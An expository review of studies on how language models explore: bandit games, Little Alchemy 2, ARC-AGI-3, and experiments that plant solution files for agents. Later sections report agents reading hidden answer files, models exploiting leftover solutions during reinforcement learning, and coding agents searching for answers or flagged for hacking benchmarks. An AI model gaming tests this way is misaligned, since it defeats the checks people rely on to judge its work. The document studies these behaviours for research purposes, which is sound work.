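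The simplest of these games is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player has a fixed number of turns on several machines, which pay out at different average rates that the player doesn't know. Each turn shows only what the chosen machine pays. The player can exploit, by choosing the machine that has paid best so far, or explore, by trying another to learn more about it.

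### Directed and random exploration

Directed exploration means choosing an option because little is known about it. Random exploration means choosing something other than the best-looking option because of noise in the decision. A single choice can't distinguish them, because a player who tries a rarely played slot machine may want to learn about it or may be choosing erratically. In 2014 the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues published a game, the horizon task, that separates the two. The player sees four payoffs from two machines and then makes either one more choice or six.

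Suppose the left machine has paid an average of 52 over three turns, and the right machine paid 50 on its only turn. The numbers in this example are invented. The player is confident that the left machine averages 52, but thinks the right one is equally likely to average 40 or 60. For simplicity, assume that one more turn on the right machine would show which average is correct.

With one choice remaining, the left machine is better, since it should give 52 points and the right one 50. With six choices remaining, staying with the left machine earns 6 × 52, or 312. If the player tries the right machine first, half the time it gives 60, and the player stays with it and earns 6 × 60, or 360. The other half of the time it gives 40, and the player goes back to the left machine for the other five choices and earns 40 + 5 × 52, or 300. The average is 330, which is 18 points more than staying with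 the left machine.

A player who explores in a directed way will therefore choose left when one choice remains and right when six remain. The player has seen the same payoffs in both cases, and only the usefulness of the information differs. To measure random exploration, researchers use games where the player has seen each machine twice, so both are equally familiar. They count how often the player picks the worse-looking machine. If that happens more often with six choices left than with one, the player is choosing more randomly when exploring might improve later choices.

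People do both. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the horizon task to 35 language models in *CogBench* and reported seven well-known ones in detail, including GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. All but one of the seven earned more than people did, yet the models hardly explored, except for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which made more random departures than people. Four free payoffs often show which machine is better, and six turns leave little time to benefit from a discovery. A player can therefore do well by exploiting from the start, which makes earnings alone a poor measure of exploration.

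### The failures of 2024

Longer games revealed a weakness in how models explore. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a game of choosing among buttons, usually for 100 rounds. The harder version had five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The researchers varied the story, the hints, the layout of past results, the form of the answer and whether the model could reason in writing before choosing.

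GPT-4 was the only model that explored satisfactorily, and it did so only when the prompt included a hint to explore, a table of the average payoff from each button, and an instruction to reason before answering. In more than 60% of runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never went back to it, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. In some other set-ups, models failed in the opposite way, pressing all the buttons about equally often and never settling on the best one.

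The successful set-up stopped working when the model was given a raw list of results instead of a table of averages. This makes it hard to tell why the other set-ups failed. A model that can't keep a running average can't work out which buttons' payoffs are still uncertain, so it may fail to explore even if it is inclined to.

The wording of the goal also affected how well models explored. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models to maximise their reward either by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by "finding out which arm has the highest probability of success". The models explored much better with the second wording. With the first, they often committed early to a poor arm. The same models did badly at searching a grid of 25 squares for a hidden prize. They kept returning to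 squares they had already visited, and telling them to consult their record of past moves only partly fixed this.

### What reasoning changed

Developers have since trained models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasoning affects exploration in three ordinary models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1). They asked the ordinary models either to answer at once or to think out loud, and varied the amount of reasoning in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

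The player had ten turns on two machines with fixed average payoffs in the stable task, and 300 turns on four machines whose averages drifted in the changing task. Zhang and colleagues compared the models with 45 people who had played the stable task and 31 who had played the changing one, all in earlier studies.

To separate the kinds of exploration, they fitted this formula to each player's choices:

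probability of choosing machine k ∝ exp(β × [Q + φS + ρR])

Q is the player's estimate of what machine k pays, and S is how uncertain that estimate is. R is 1 if the player chose machine k last time and 0 otherwise. β, φ and ρ describe the player. A player with a low β chooses more randomly, which is random exploration. A player with a high φ favours uncertain machines, which is directed exploration, and one with a high ρ tends to repeat the last choice.

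In another invented example, machine A has an estimate of 52 and an uncertainty of 1, machine B has 50 and 4, and the player has no habit of repeating. With β at 0.5 and φ at 0, the player chooses B 27% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises this to 45%, because the player's choices become more random. If β stays at 0.5 and φ rises to 1, the player chooses B 62% of the time, because B's uncertainty now counts in its favour.

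In the stable task, the ordinary models made noisier choices than people and gave less weight to uncertainty. Thinking out loud reduced the noise and increased directed exploration, and more reasoning had the same effects in the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the human level of directed exploration, and o3-mini exceeded it.

The changing task was harder for the models. When payoffs drift, earlier observations become outdated, so a good player occasionally returns to machines it hasn't tried recently. People did this, but ordinary Gemini and DeepSeek models had a negative φ even when they wrote out their reasoning, meaning they tended to avoid the machines they had the least information about. Reasoning models showed almost no directed exploration. Models typically settled on a favourite by about round 50, as if the payoffs were fixed, and adjusted only after much contrary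 evidence.

Reasoning still helped the models earn more in the changing task. People did best, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came fairly close. A model can evidently narrow the gap by using what it observes more carefully, without deliberately exploring.

Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the temperature of the ordinary models made no significant difference to either kind of exploration. This helps to rule out sampling noise, which makes many other tests of curiosity-like behaviour hard to interpret.

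The result for o3-mini is less secure. At its high reasoning setting, it chose the best-looking machine 95% of the time in the stable task, compared with 89% for people, so its above-human φ is based on only about one choice in twenty. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a different formula, which measures how quickly a player's random exploration declines with experience. By that measure, however, o3-mini explored too little and settled too soon on machines that did well early.

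### Training that makes models greedier

If models explore badly, an obvious remedy is to train them on bandit problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, did this with two small Qwen 2.5 models. One of their methods rewarded the model with the payoffs themselves. Another rewarded it for making the same choice as upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm that always picks the machine with the highest value of

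average payoff + C × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far, n is the number of turns on that machine, and C sets how much to explore. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, so UCB explores in a directed way by design.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model over 64 games, each with five machines and 300 turns. "Greedy" is a program that always picks the machine that looks best so far.

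| Player | Average payoff | Chose the best machine | Chose the best-looking machine | Games without the best machine in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 |

Training raised the model's earnings and made its choices much greedier. Before training, it wasted many turns on machines despite good evidence that they were poor. Afterwards, it usually found the best machine and stayed with it, but in a few games it stopped choosing that machine altogether. The last column converts the suffix failure rates that Chen and colleagues report into numbers of games. The shift towards greedy choices is clear, but the difference between six games and three is too small to show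 that the trained model was more likely than UCB to abandon the best machine.

The model's written reasoning suggests how this happened. In 98% of its explanations, the version trained to match UCB used its own formula, which replaces ln t with ln(n + 1), where t is the number of turns so far and n is the number of times the machine has been tried. With C at 0.5, as in UCB's settings, UCB gives a machine that has been tried twice a bonus of 0.70 after 50 turns and 0.84 after 300. The bonus for a neglected machine therefore keeps growing until UCB tries it again. Under the model's formula, the bonus is 0.37 at both points, so two unlucky payoffs can stop the model from trying a good machine again for the rest of the game.

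Late in a game, UCB mostly picks the machine with the best average so far, so a model can match most of its choices without learning why it sometimes picks another. Training for reward can improve a model's results while making it less likely to explore options it has rarely tried.

### Little Alchemy 2

Bandit problems offer a handful of options, and the only thing to learn is how much reward each one gives. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a more open-ended game, Little Alchemy 2. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them in pairs to make new elements, which can then be combined too. The game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452 make anything.

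Each model had 500 attempts. Llama 3.1 8B found 9 elements on average, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 found 177. People found 42 within their first 500 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human level.

The human figure comes from 29,493 players, who made about 4.7 million attempts, or roughly 159 each, and 90% of them stopped before reaching 500. People reached 42 in far fewer attempts than the ordinary models had, and those models still fell short of it. The gap between people and o1 partly reflects persistence, because people could stop when the game became dull and the models had to go on.

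Pan and colleagues measured two reasons for choosing an element. One is uncertainty:

U = √(ln T / (t + 1))

T is the number of attempts so far, and t is how many of them used the element. After 100 attempts, an element the player has never used scores √(4.61 / 1), or 2.15, and one used nine times scores √(4.61 / 10), or 0.68. A player driven by uncertainty will prefer the unused element, whichever one it is.

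The other is empowerment, or how much a choice opens up. For a pair of elements A and B:

E(A, B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ P(result is i) × E(i)

The sum covers every element i that the pair might produce, and E(i) reflects how many new elements i would make possible. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. If E(i) were that count, a pair with a 10% chance of producing "human" would score 8.3, and a pair certain to produce "alien" would score 1. The researchers instead took their values from a neural network that an earlier team had built for this game, and raised or lowered them as attempts succeeded or failed.

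GPT-4o and the Llama models mostly followed uncertainty, and empowerment had almost no influence on their choices. People and o1 used both, but o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. This fits the game, where almost any pair works at first but blind guesses soon stop working.

The uncertainty measure may overstate how much the ordinary models were seeking the unknown. Raising the temperature made their choices follow uncertainty more and left empowerment unchanged, but temperature only adds noise. A model that keeps repeating the same few pairs will reach unused elements more often when its choices are noisier, and the formula counts this as seeking the unknown.

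A model's prior knowledge also makes these results harder to interpret. Little Alchemy 2 is a popular game, and players have posted its recipes online, so o1 may have remembered some of the answers. The visible reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 suggests that it, at least, wasn't relying on recall. On its 200th attempt, it went through its inventory, ruled out pairs that had already failed, and chose city and water because they might make a port or harbour. It noted that it didn't know whether the game had such a combination, and the attempt failed. This is sensible guessing from the meanings of words, which is a large part of what the empowerment score rewards. A model that understands the world better will score higher on empowerment even if it is no more inclined to explore.

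### Do models "think too fast"?

The study's title comes from an analysis of Llama 3.1 70B's internals. Pan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the activity at each layer and searched for the features that best tracked uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices.

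Of the model's 80 layers, layer 2 contained the best match for uncertainty (a correlation of .73) and layer 72 the best match for empowerment (.55). The feature that best predicted the choice was in layer 1. The researchers concluded that the model chooses before it has computed what each element could lead to.

The analysis shows that the model holds some information about empowerment, so ignorance of what the elements mean doesn't fully explain its weak play. There is also causal evidence, since the model's choices followed empowerment even less when the researchers switched off the empowerment feature.

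The model produces its answer only after all 80 layers have run, so a feature in layer 1 could predict the choice without the model having decided there. In this game, the feature might track how often an element has appeared in past attempts. The uncertainty score requires only such a count, which a model can pick up from the text almost immediately. To judge what an element might lead to, the model has to work with meanings, which usually takes more layers.

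Switching off the uncertainty feature doesn't settle the question either, because the model then produced mostly invalid moves, so the feature seems to matter for following the game at all. The analysis also covered only Llama models, so it can't explain why o1 did so much better. That is most likely because o1 writes out its reasoning, which lets it use the results of its upper layers before choosing a move. When GPT-4o was asked to reason and avoid repeats, its average rose to 43 elements, about the human figure. Pan and colleagues found no significant improvement, but they had only a few runs, so their test could easily have missed a real one.

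### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released a test that requires exploration. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. The player can press a few keys and click on squares, but isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects, so factual knowledge about the world doesn't help. They tried each game on ten members of the public and kept only games that at least two of them finished.

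The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the number of actions taken by the median person who completed the level. If that person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. A model that finishes only the first three levels, using twice the human number of actions on each, gets (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15, or 10% for the game.

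At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The scores were this low mainly because the models finished almost none of the levels that counted, rather than because the scoring formula is severe. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just inside that limit would still have scored 4%.

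Results were very different six months later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another, the "provider adapter". In the second set-up, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. With the provider adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the system condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives the model a better memory but no advice about the games, so the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far in crediting the scaffold.

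With a scaffold that people wrote for particular games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch, so the more precise figures deserve some caution.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026). It did so only with the provider adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

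The gap of about 37 points between GPT-6 Astra's two scores suggests that when a model explores poorly, including in the older studies, it may have forgotten what it already tried. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' table of averages and the ARC adapter both helped with memory, and each took a model from weak exploration to good.

ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for the objects in each game and the rules that seemed to govern them. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, extended the program when guards and patrols appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is close to what computer scientists mean by improving a model of the world through interaction, and it shows that the 2026 models have a skill the 2024 models lacked.

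### Exploring in order to win

This skill is not yet evidence of curiosity, because in all these tests the information was useful. By contrast, a monkey that gives up juice to learn a result it can't change gains only the knowledge. In the bandit studies, the models were told to earn as much as they could. The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes choosing a goal as something an agent does from "its own intrinsic drive" and cues in the game, but the standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win," so the model only has to find out what winning consists of.

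The ARC scoring penalises curiosity. Suppose a person finishes a level in 20 actions, and a model could do the same but takes ten more to examine an odd-looking shape that has nothing to do with winning. Its score for the level falls from 100% to (20/30)², or 44%. Some of the extra actions that people took may have come from curiosity, though confusion would produce them too.

Simple programs can also explore. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes one that tracks the game states it has reached and uses basic visual rules to decide what to try next. It did far better than the leading language models of the time on early versions of the games. UCB is simpler still, since it explores only because one term in its formula favours options it has tried less often. We don't need to suppose that either program wants to find things out, or that a language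 model does when it succeeds at the same games.

The horizon task could test curiosity if the focus shifted to the case where only one choice remains, since learning about the less familiar machine is then useless. In the example with 52 and 50 points, a player who picks that machine anyway gives up two points on average for information they can't use. But that choice might still reflect a taste for gambling. A cleaner version would let the player collect from the better machine and then offer to show, for a point or two, what the other would have paid out.

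## Do agents look into things they did not expect to find?

A model playing a bandit game explores because that is how it wins. An agent doing ordinary work follows a rough plan and sometimes comes across something it wasn't looking for. Environmental curiosity means noticing and investigating such an observation when it is relevant to the task. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested for it by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. The agents usually saw the solutions, but they used them in 37 to 50% of runs on one benchmark and in fewer than 7% on another.

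This is not curiosity for its own sake, because a planted solution helps the agent finish its job.

### Planting the answer

The experiment used three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has 80 command-line tasks, such as scraping data from a web page. In SWE-Bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real Python projects. In AppWorld, they do everyday tasks, such as messaging a roommate, in simulated versions of nine apps.

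For Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues put a file, normally called solution.sh, in the folder where the agent starts work. For AppWorld, they added a command called "solution" to the list of available commands, with documentation stating that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They call this technique solution injection. A run counts as a discovery if the file or command appeared in the agent's terminal output, even if the agent ignored it. It counts as an interaction if the agent opened or used the solution.

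Agents usually had ten attempts at each task, and the rates come from a standard formula:

interaction@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of attempts at a task, c is the number that included an interaction, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the chance that at least one of k attempts, drawn at random from the n, included an interaction. Discovery@k uses the same formula, but c is the number of attempts that included a discovery.

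If an agent interacts with the solution in 5 of 10 attempts, interaction@1 is 1 − 5/10, or 0.50. There are 45 ways to pick two of the attempts, and 10 of these pairs include no interaction, so interaction@2 is 1 − 10/45, or 0.78.

The table shows single-attempt results for two open-weight models from 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. The fifth column shows interactions divided by discoveries.

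| Model | Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, if seen | Passed without a planted solution | Passed with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | Terminal-Bench | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | SWE-Bench | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | SWE-Bench | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
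| gpt-oss-120b | AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | AppWorld | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b used the command in 0.53% of runs. This is probably three runs out of 570, since the percentages fit 57 tasks with ten attempts each. The planted solution made almost no difference to how many tasks either model passed.

The Terminal-Bench results give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that agents ignore discovered solutions in most runs. gpt-oss-120b did ignore them in most runs, but GLM-4.7 used the solution in nearly two-thirds of the runs where it saw one. Over ten attempts per task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in 66 of the 80 tasks (82.5%). If it had the same 37% chance of using the solution on every attempt at every task, that figure would be about 99%, so the chance must depend on the task.

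### Tools, reasoning and prompts

When Engländer and colleagues added a file-editing tool to agents that otherwise had only a command line, the agents interacted with the solution file less often in all four SWE-Bench comparisons. With gpt-oss-120b, the interaction rate fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in the Terminus scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent. Agents saw the file about as often as before in Terminus and more often in SWE-agent, so the drop was not simply due to their seeing it less.

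Engländer and colleagues write that the set-ups with the most environmental curiosity also did best on the ordinary benchmarks. The editing tool is an exception. In SWE-agent, it raised gpt-oss-120b's success on ordinary SWE-Bench tasks from 5.8% to 50.8% but halved the model's use of the planted file. An agent with a good tool for the job may have less reason to look at anything else.

Scaffolds may matter less for agents doing scientific work. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs and attributes 41.4% of the explained variation in performance and behaviour to the underlying model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

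More reasoning raised the share of solutions that agents used after seeing them, whereas more tools lowered it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 17.65% of the solutions it saw at its low reasoning setting, about 37% at medium and 45.69% at high. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, so a lack of randomness does not explain why the agents' choices were too uniform.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning on Terminal-Bench:

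| Prompt | Used the planted solution | Passed ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| With an instruction to explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Also told to be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Told to explore and reflect after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Told to explore and investigate every file | 37.1% | 44.5% |

Telling the agent to be curious added less than one percentage point. All the other Terminal-Bench results, including the headline figures, use the prompt in the bottom row by default. That prompt includes the instruction that the agent "must investigate every file you discovered" before starting the task. Some of the 37% therefore reflects obedience, and an agent that skipped the file was disobeying an instruction as well as failing to be curious. The 23% under the basic prompt is a better estimate of what this model does unasked.

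The prompts for the other benchmarks may also help explain why use was lower there. The SWE-Bench prompt sets out five steps, from reading the relevant code to checking the repair, and none of them involves stray files. The AppWorld prompt tells the agent to list the available commands, which is why nearly every run counts as a discovery. "Solution" was one of about eleven entries in that list, most of them app names, which makes it a much weaker test of curiosity than an odd file in a small folder.

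### Training on examples

Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned Cohere's Command A Reasoning to imitate gpt-oss-120b's work on agent tasks. They had gpt-oss-120b attempt each training task five times and kept the shortest successful attempt. They trained one version on a broad range of terminal tasks, another on AppWorld tasks and a third on code repairs.

On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld passed more tasks than the broadly trained one in a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%), but slightly fewer over ten attempts. It also used the planted command at least once in fewer tasks (26.9% against 41.5%). The paper's main text gives 29.8% instead of 26.9%, which still leaves a clear gap. The lower figure is the average of three training runs (33.3%, 26.3% and 21.1%) and the higher one is the average of the first two, so the text was probably written before the third run.

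Narrow training produced less environmental curiosity than broad training did. The researchers conclude that narrow training suppresses it, but their results don't establish that. Without agent examples, the model passed only about 5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, so there was no capable agent to use as a baseline. Even the narrowly trained version used the AppWorld command in 3.7% of runs, seven times as often as gpt-oss-120b, the model it had learned from.

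They also conclude that curiosity does not transfer between kinds of task. On SWE-Bench, the version trained on code repairs used 21.5% of the planted solutions, while the one trained on terminal tasks used 14.8%. But on Terminal-Bench the rates were 47.5% and 50.3%, so most of the behaviour did carry over. The code-repair version was also trained only once, so small differences are hard to interpret.

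The researchers tried to train the behaviour directly in three ways, none of which raised the interaction rate. In the first, they generated many examples and kept those in which the agent's first action showed curiosity. In the second, they removed files partway through an example and later put them back, to teach the model that its surroundings can change. In the third, they inserted disruptive steps that the agent had to recover from, but did not train the model to imitate those steps.

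Engländer and colleagues think the cause is the training examples that developers normally use. In these examples, an expert agent looks for something, finds it and moves on, and nothing in its surroundings contradicts the plan. A model trained on thousands of them learns to fetch what it expects and never practises reacting to a surprise. They expect reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit.

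That prediction looks doubtful when models are rewarded for using a stray answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, models exploited finished solutions that the developers had accidentally left in the environment. All three failed attempts relied on imitation, so they do not show that rewards would also fail.

### Did the agents hold back on purpose?

An agent might leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating, or because it suspects a trap. To check, Engländer and colleagues took the runs in which an agent saw the solution but did not use it. They had GLM-4.7 assign each sighting to one of five categories, based on the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns. They checked 50 of these decisions by hand and found the quoted evidence correct in every case.

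| What the agent did (% of runs without use) | gpt-oss, Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss, AppWorld | gpt-oss, SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7, AppWorld | GLM-4.7, SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned it | 50.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| Mentioned it, planned nothing | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Suspected a trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
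| Preferred its own approach | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Planned to use it but didn't | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros are strong evidence against the idea that agents feared a trap. They are weaker evidence against the idea that agents saw copying as cheating, because the trap category covers only solutions that the agent considered untrustworthy or adversarial. An agent that thought copying was dishonest would more naturally fall under "preferred its own approach". That category never exceeds 4.9%, so stated concerns about cheating can explain at most about one case in twenty.

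However, the judge could see only what the agents wrote. Developers train agents not to obey instructions hidden in files and web pages, since attackers put them there. If this training also teaches a model to pass over suspicious text without comment, the judge would classify its silence as inattention.

Changing the file's name also tests whether agents avoid the solution because using it looks like cheating. If they do, they should be more willing to open a file with an innocuous name. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was called README.md and in 37.1% when it was called solution.sh. On SWE-Bench, the rate was 7.0% with the name SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md and 8.4% with SOLUTION.sh. The name made little difference, which fits inattention better than avoidance.

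The researchers also gave gpt-oss-120b increasing amounts of help on Terminal-Bench:

| Help | Used the file | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| File present, no further help | 37.1% | 55.9% |
| On seeing the file, asked whether anything observed was relevant | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| No file, solution inserted into the agent's first thought | – | 61.7% |
| No file, solution included in the task prompt | – | 76.3% |
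| File present, told to find and run it | 95.0% | 81.7% |

The agent was clearly able to use a solution. But a user who supplies the answer or orders the agent to run it also makes clear that using it is allowed, so the last two rows don't show whether an agent that leaves a solution unused failed to notice it or held back. The same solution helped much more in the user's prompt than in the agent's own first thought, which suggests that its apparent source matters.

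The request to reflect is better evidence because it didn't name the file or give permission to copy. It raised use of the file by 16 points, so in those runs the agent had lacked only a reason to stop and think. The agent still didn't use the file in almost half of the runs.

### Agents that expect to manage alone

An agent may also ignore a possible shortcut because it expects to finish without one. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) gave models long-division problems and several tools whose names and descriptions did not reveal what the tools did. They scored each run as if one of the tools would have given the answer. The smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 2 billion weights, tried that tool in 29% of cases, and the largest, with 27 billion, in 2%. The largest model did the division itself and solved 157 of 180 problems that way.

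When the researchers said that exactly one tool could solve the problem, without saying which, the large model's rate rose from 2% to 60%. The model had been able to search before it was told this, but it had no indication that searching would help.

Confidence could explain why a strong agent skips solution.sh on an easy task, but it explains the AppWorld results poorly. At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b passed only 3.2% of ordinary AppWorld tasks. It saw the "solution" command in 97% of runs and never used it. If it didn't use the command because it was confident, that confidence was misplaced, since it failed almost all the ordinary tasks.

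*ACCORD* (2026) describes that kind of misplaced confidence, drawing partly on AppWorld failures. Agents often assumed what a note or record contained instead of reading it. After handling a task with commands they knew, they did not check whether it also required other commands. An agent that has decided to send a message with the phone app will scan the list of commands for the word "phone".

### Models from 2026

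Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-solution experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in *Lightweight Tool Probing* and distinguish three ways an agent can fail to benefit from a tool: it never investigates the tool, it investigates but learns nothing useful, or it learns something useful but doesn't apply it. As a remedy, they tried out the tools beforehand and showed the agent the results, which raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on a tool-use benchmark from 41.75% to 49.75%.

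*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel, though it treats looking into unexpected files as misconduct. The study hid answer files beside text games such as Wordle and Sudoku, and recorded a "hack" whenever a model read one. Over a series of three games, the hack rate was 0% for GPT-5.4, 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11% for gpt-oss-120b and 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. These rates count only reads, so they don't distinguish a model that never looked in the folder from one that saw the file and didn't open it.

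In further tests with five models, most hacked more as the games got harder, which fits the idea that agents look for help when they expect to need it. An explicit ban on hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. These newer models therefore respond to what they think is allowed, and the cheating objection is stronger for them than for the two models that Engländer and colleagues had the judge assess. Roth and colleagues concede the reverse problem, that an agent "may open files out of curiosity rather than to cheat".

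Other recent work confirms that newer agents can act on answers they find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly all of eight newer coding models searched for the answer on hard tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 did not. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports an audit of 500 successful Terminal-Bench runs by a new model. The judge flagged 24 of them (4.8%) as hacking, some because the agent had read or downloaded the answer. Models also don't seem generally wary of looking. In *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), four of five models opened records even though the rules implied that reading them would put the models at a disadvantage.

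But searching for an answer differs from environmental curiosity, because an agent that searches for a finished solution already knows what it wants. The planted-solution experiment tests whether an agent reacts to something it was not seeking, and a model could be very good at the first and poor at the second. It would help to repeat the experiment with prompts that permit, forbid or don't mention the use of existing solutions. If use rose sharply with permission, the agents had been holding back, but if it stayed low even then, they were probably not registering what they saw.

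Following up an odd result is part of scientific work, so studies of that work avoid the question of cheating. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from biological data. The Claude agents noticed it was missing but mostly did not act on this, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. When the researchers reversed the evidence, agents often kept their original answer, usually without mentioning a conflict.

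In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve recent models in simulated rooms where one law of physics was altered. In one room, heavier objects fell more slowly. The researchers gave the models no hint of this and only told them to "explore freely and report what you learn". GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, while the other eleven models never did.

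A model can score zero even if it investigated something strange. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. In other runs, models investigated an oddity but worked out only part of the law. The overall scores therefore depend on scientific skill as well as curiosity.

Records of individual runs are more informative. In one room, a constant force pushed a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object suspended the force for a while. GPT-6 Astra was holding a blue ball, about to test a collision, when the red ball started moving by itself. It postponed the test, measured the delay and found its cause. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its planned tests.

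When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%, so it had been missing some laws that it was able to find. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 did not help. The model stopped after about 40 turns in both cases, sometimes with its own questions still unanswered.

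## What do models choose when nobody sets a task, and do they prefer what is new?

A model with a task has a reason to ignore anything unrelated to it, so several research groups have recorded what models do without one. Most models return to a few habitual subjects, which differ from model to model. Whether any model prefers new things to familiar ones is a separate question, and the evidence on it is very limited.

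### Eighteen runs with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models from 2025 into a scaffold that ran in cycles. At the end of each cycle the agent wrote a private note, which it received at the start of the next. It could also save things to a memory that lasted the whole run, and send messages to a human operator. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

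| Model | Built a project | Ran experiments on itself | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
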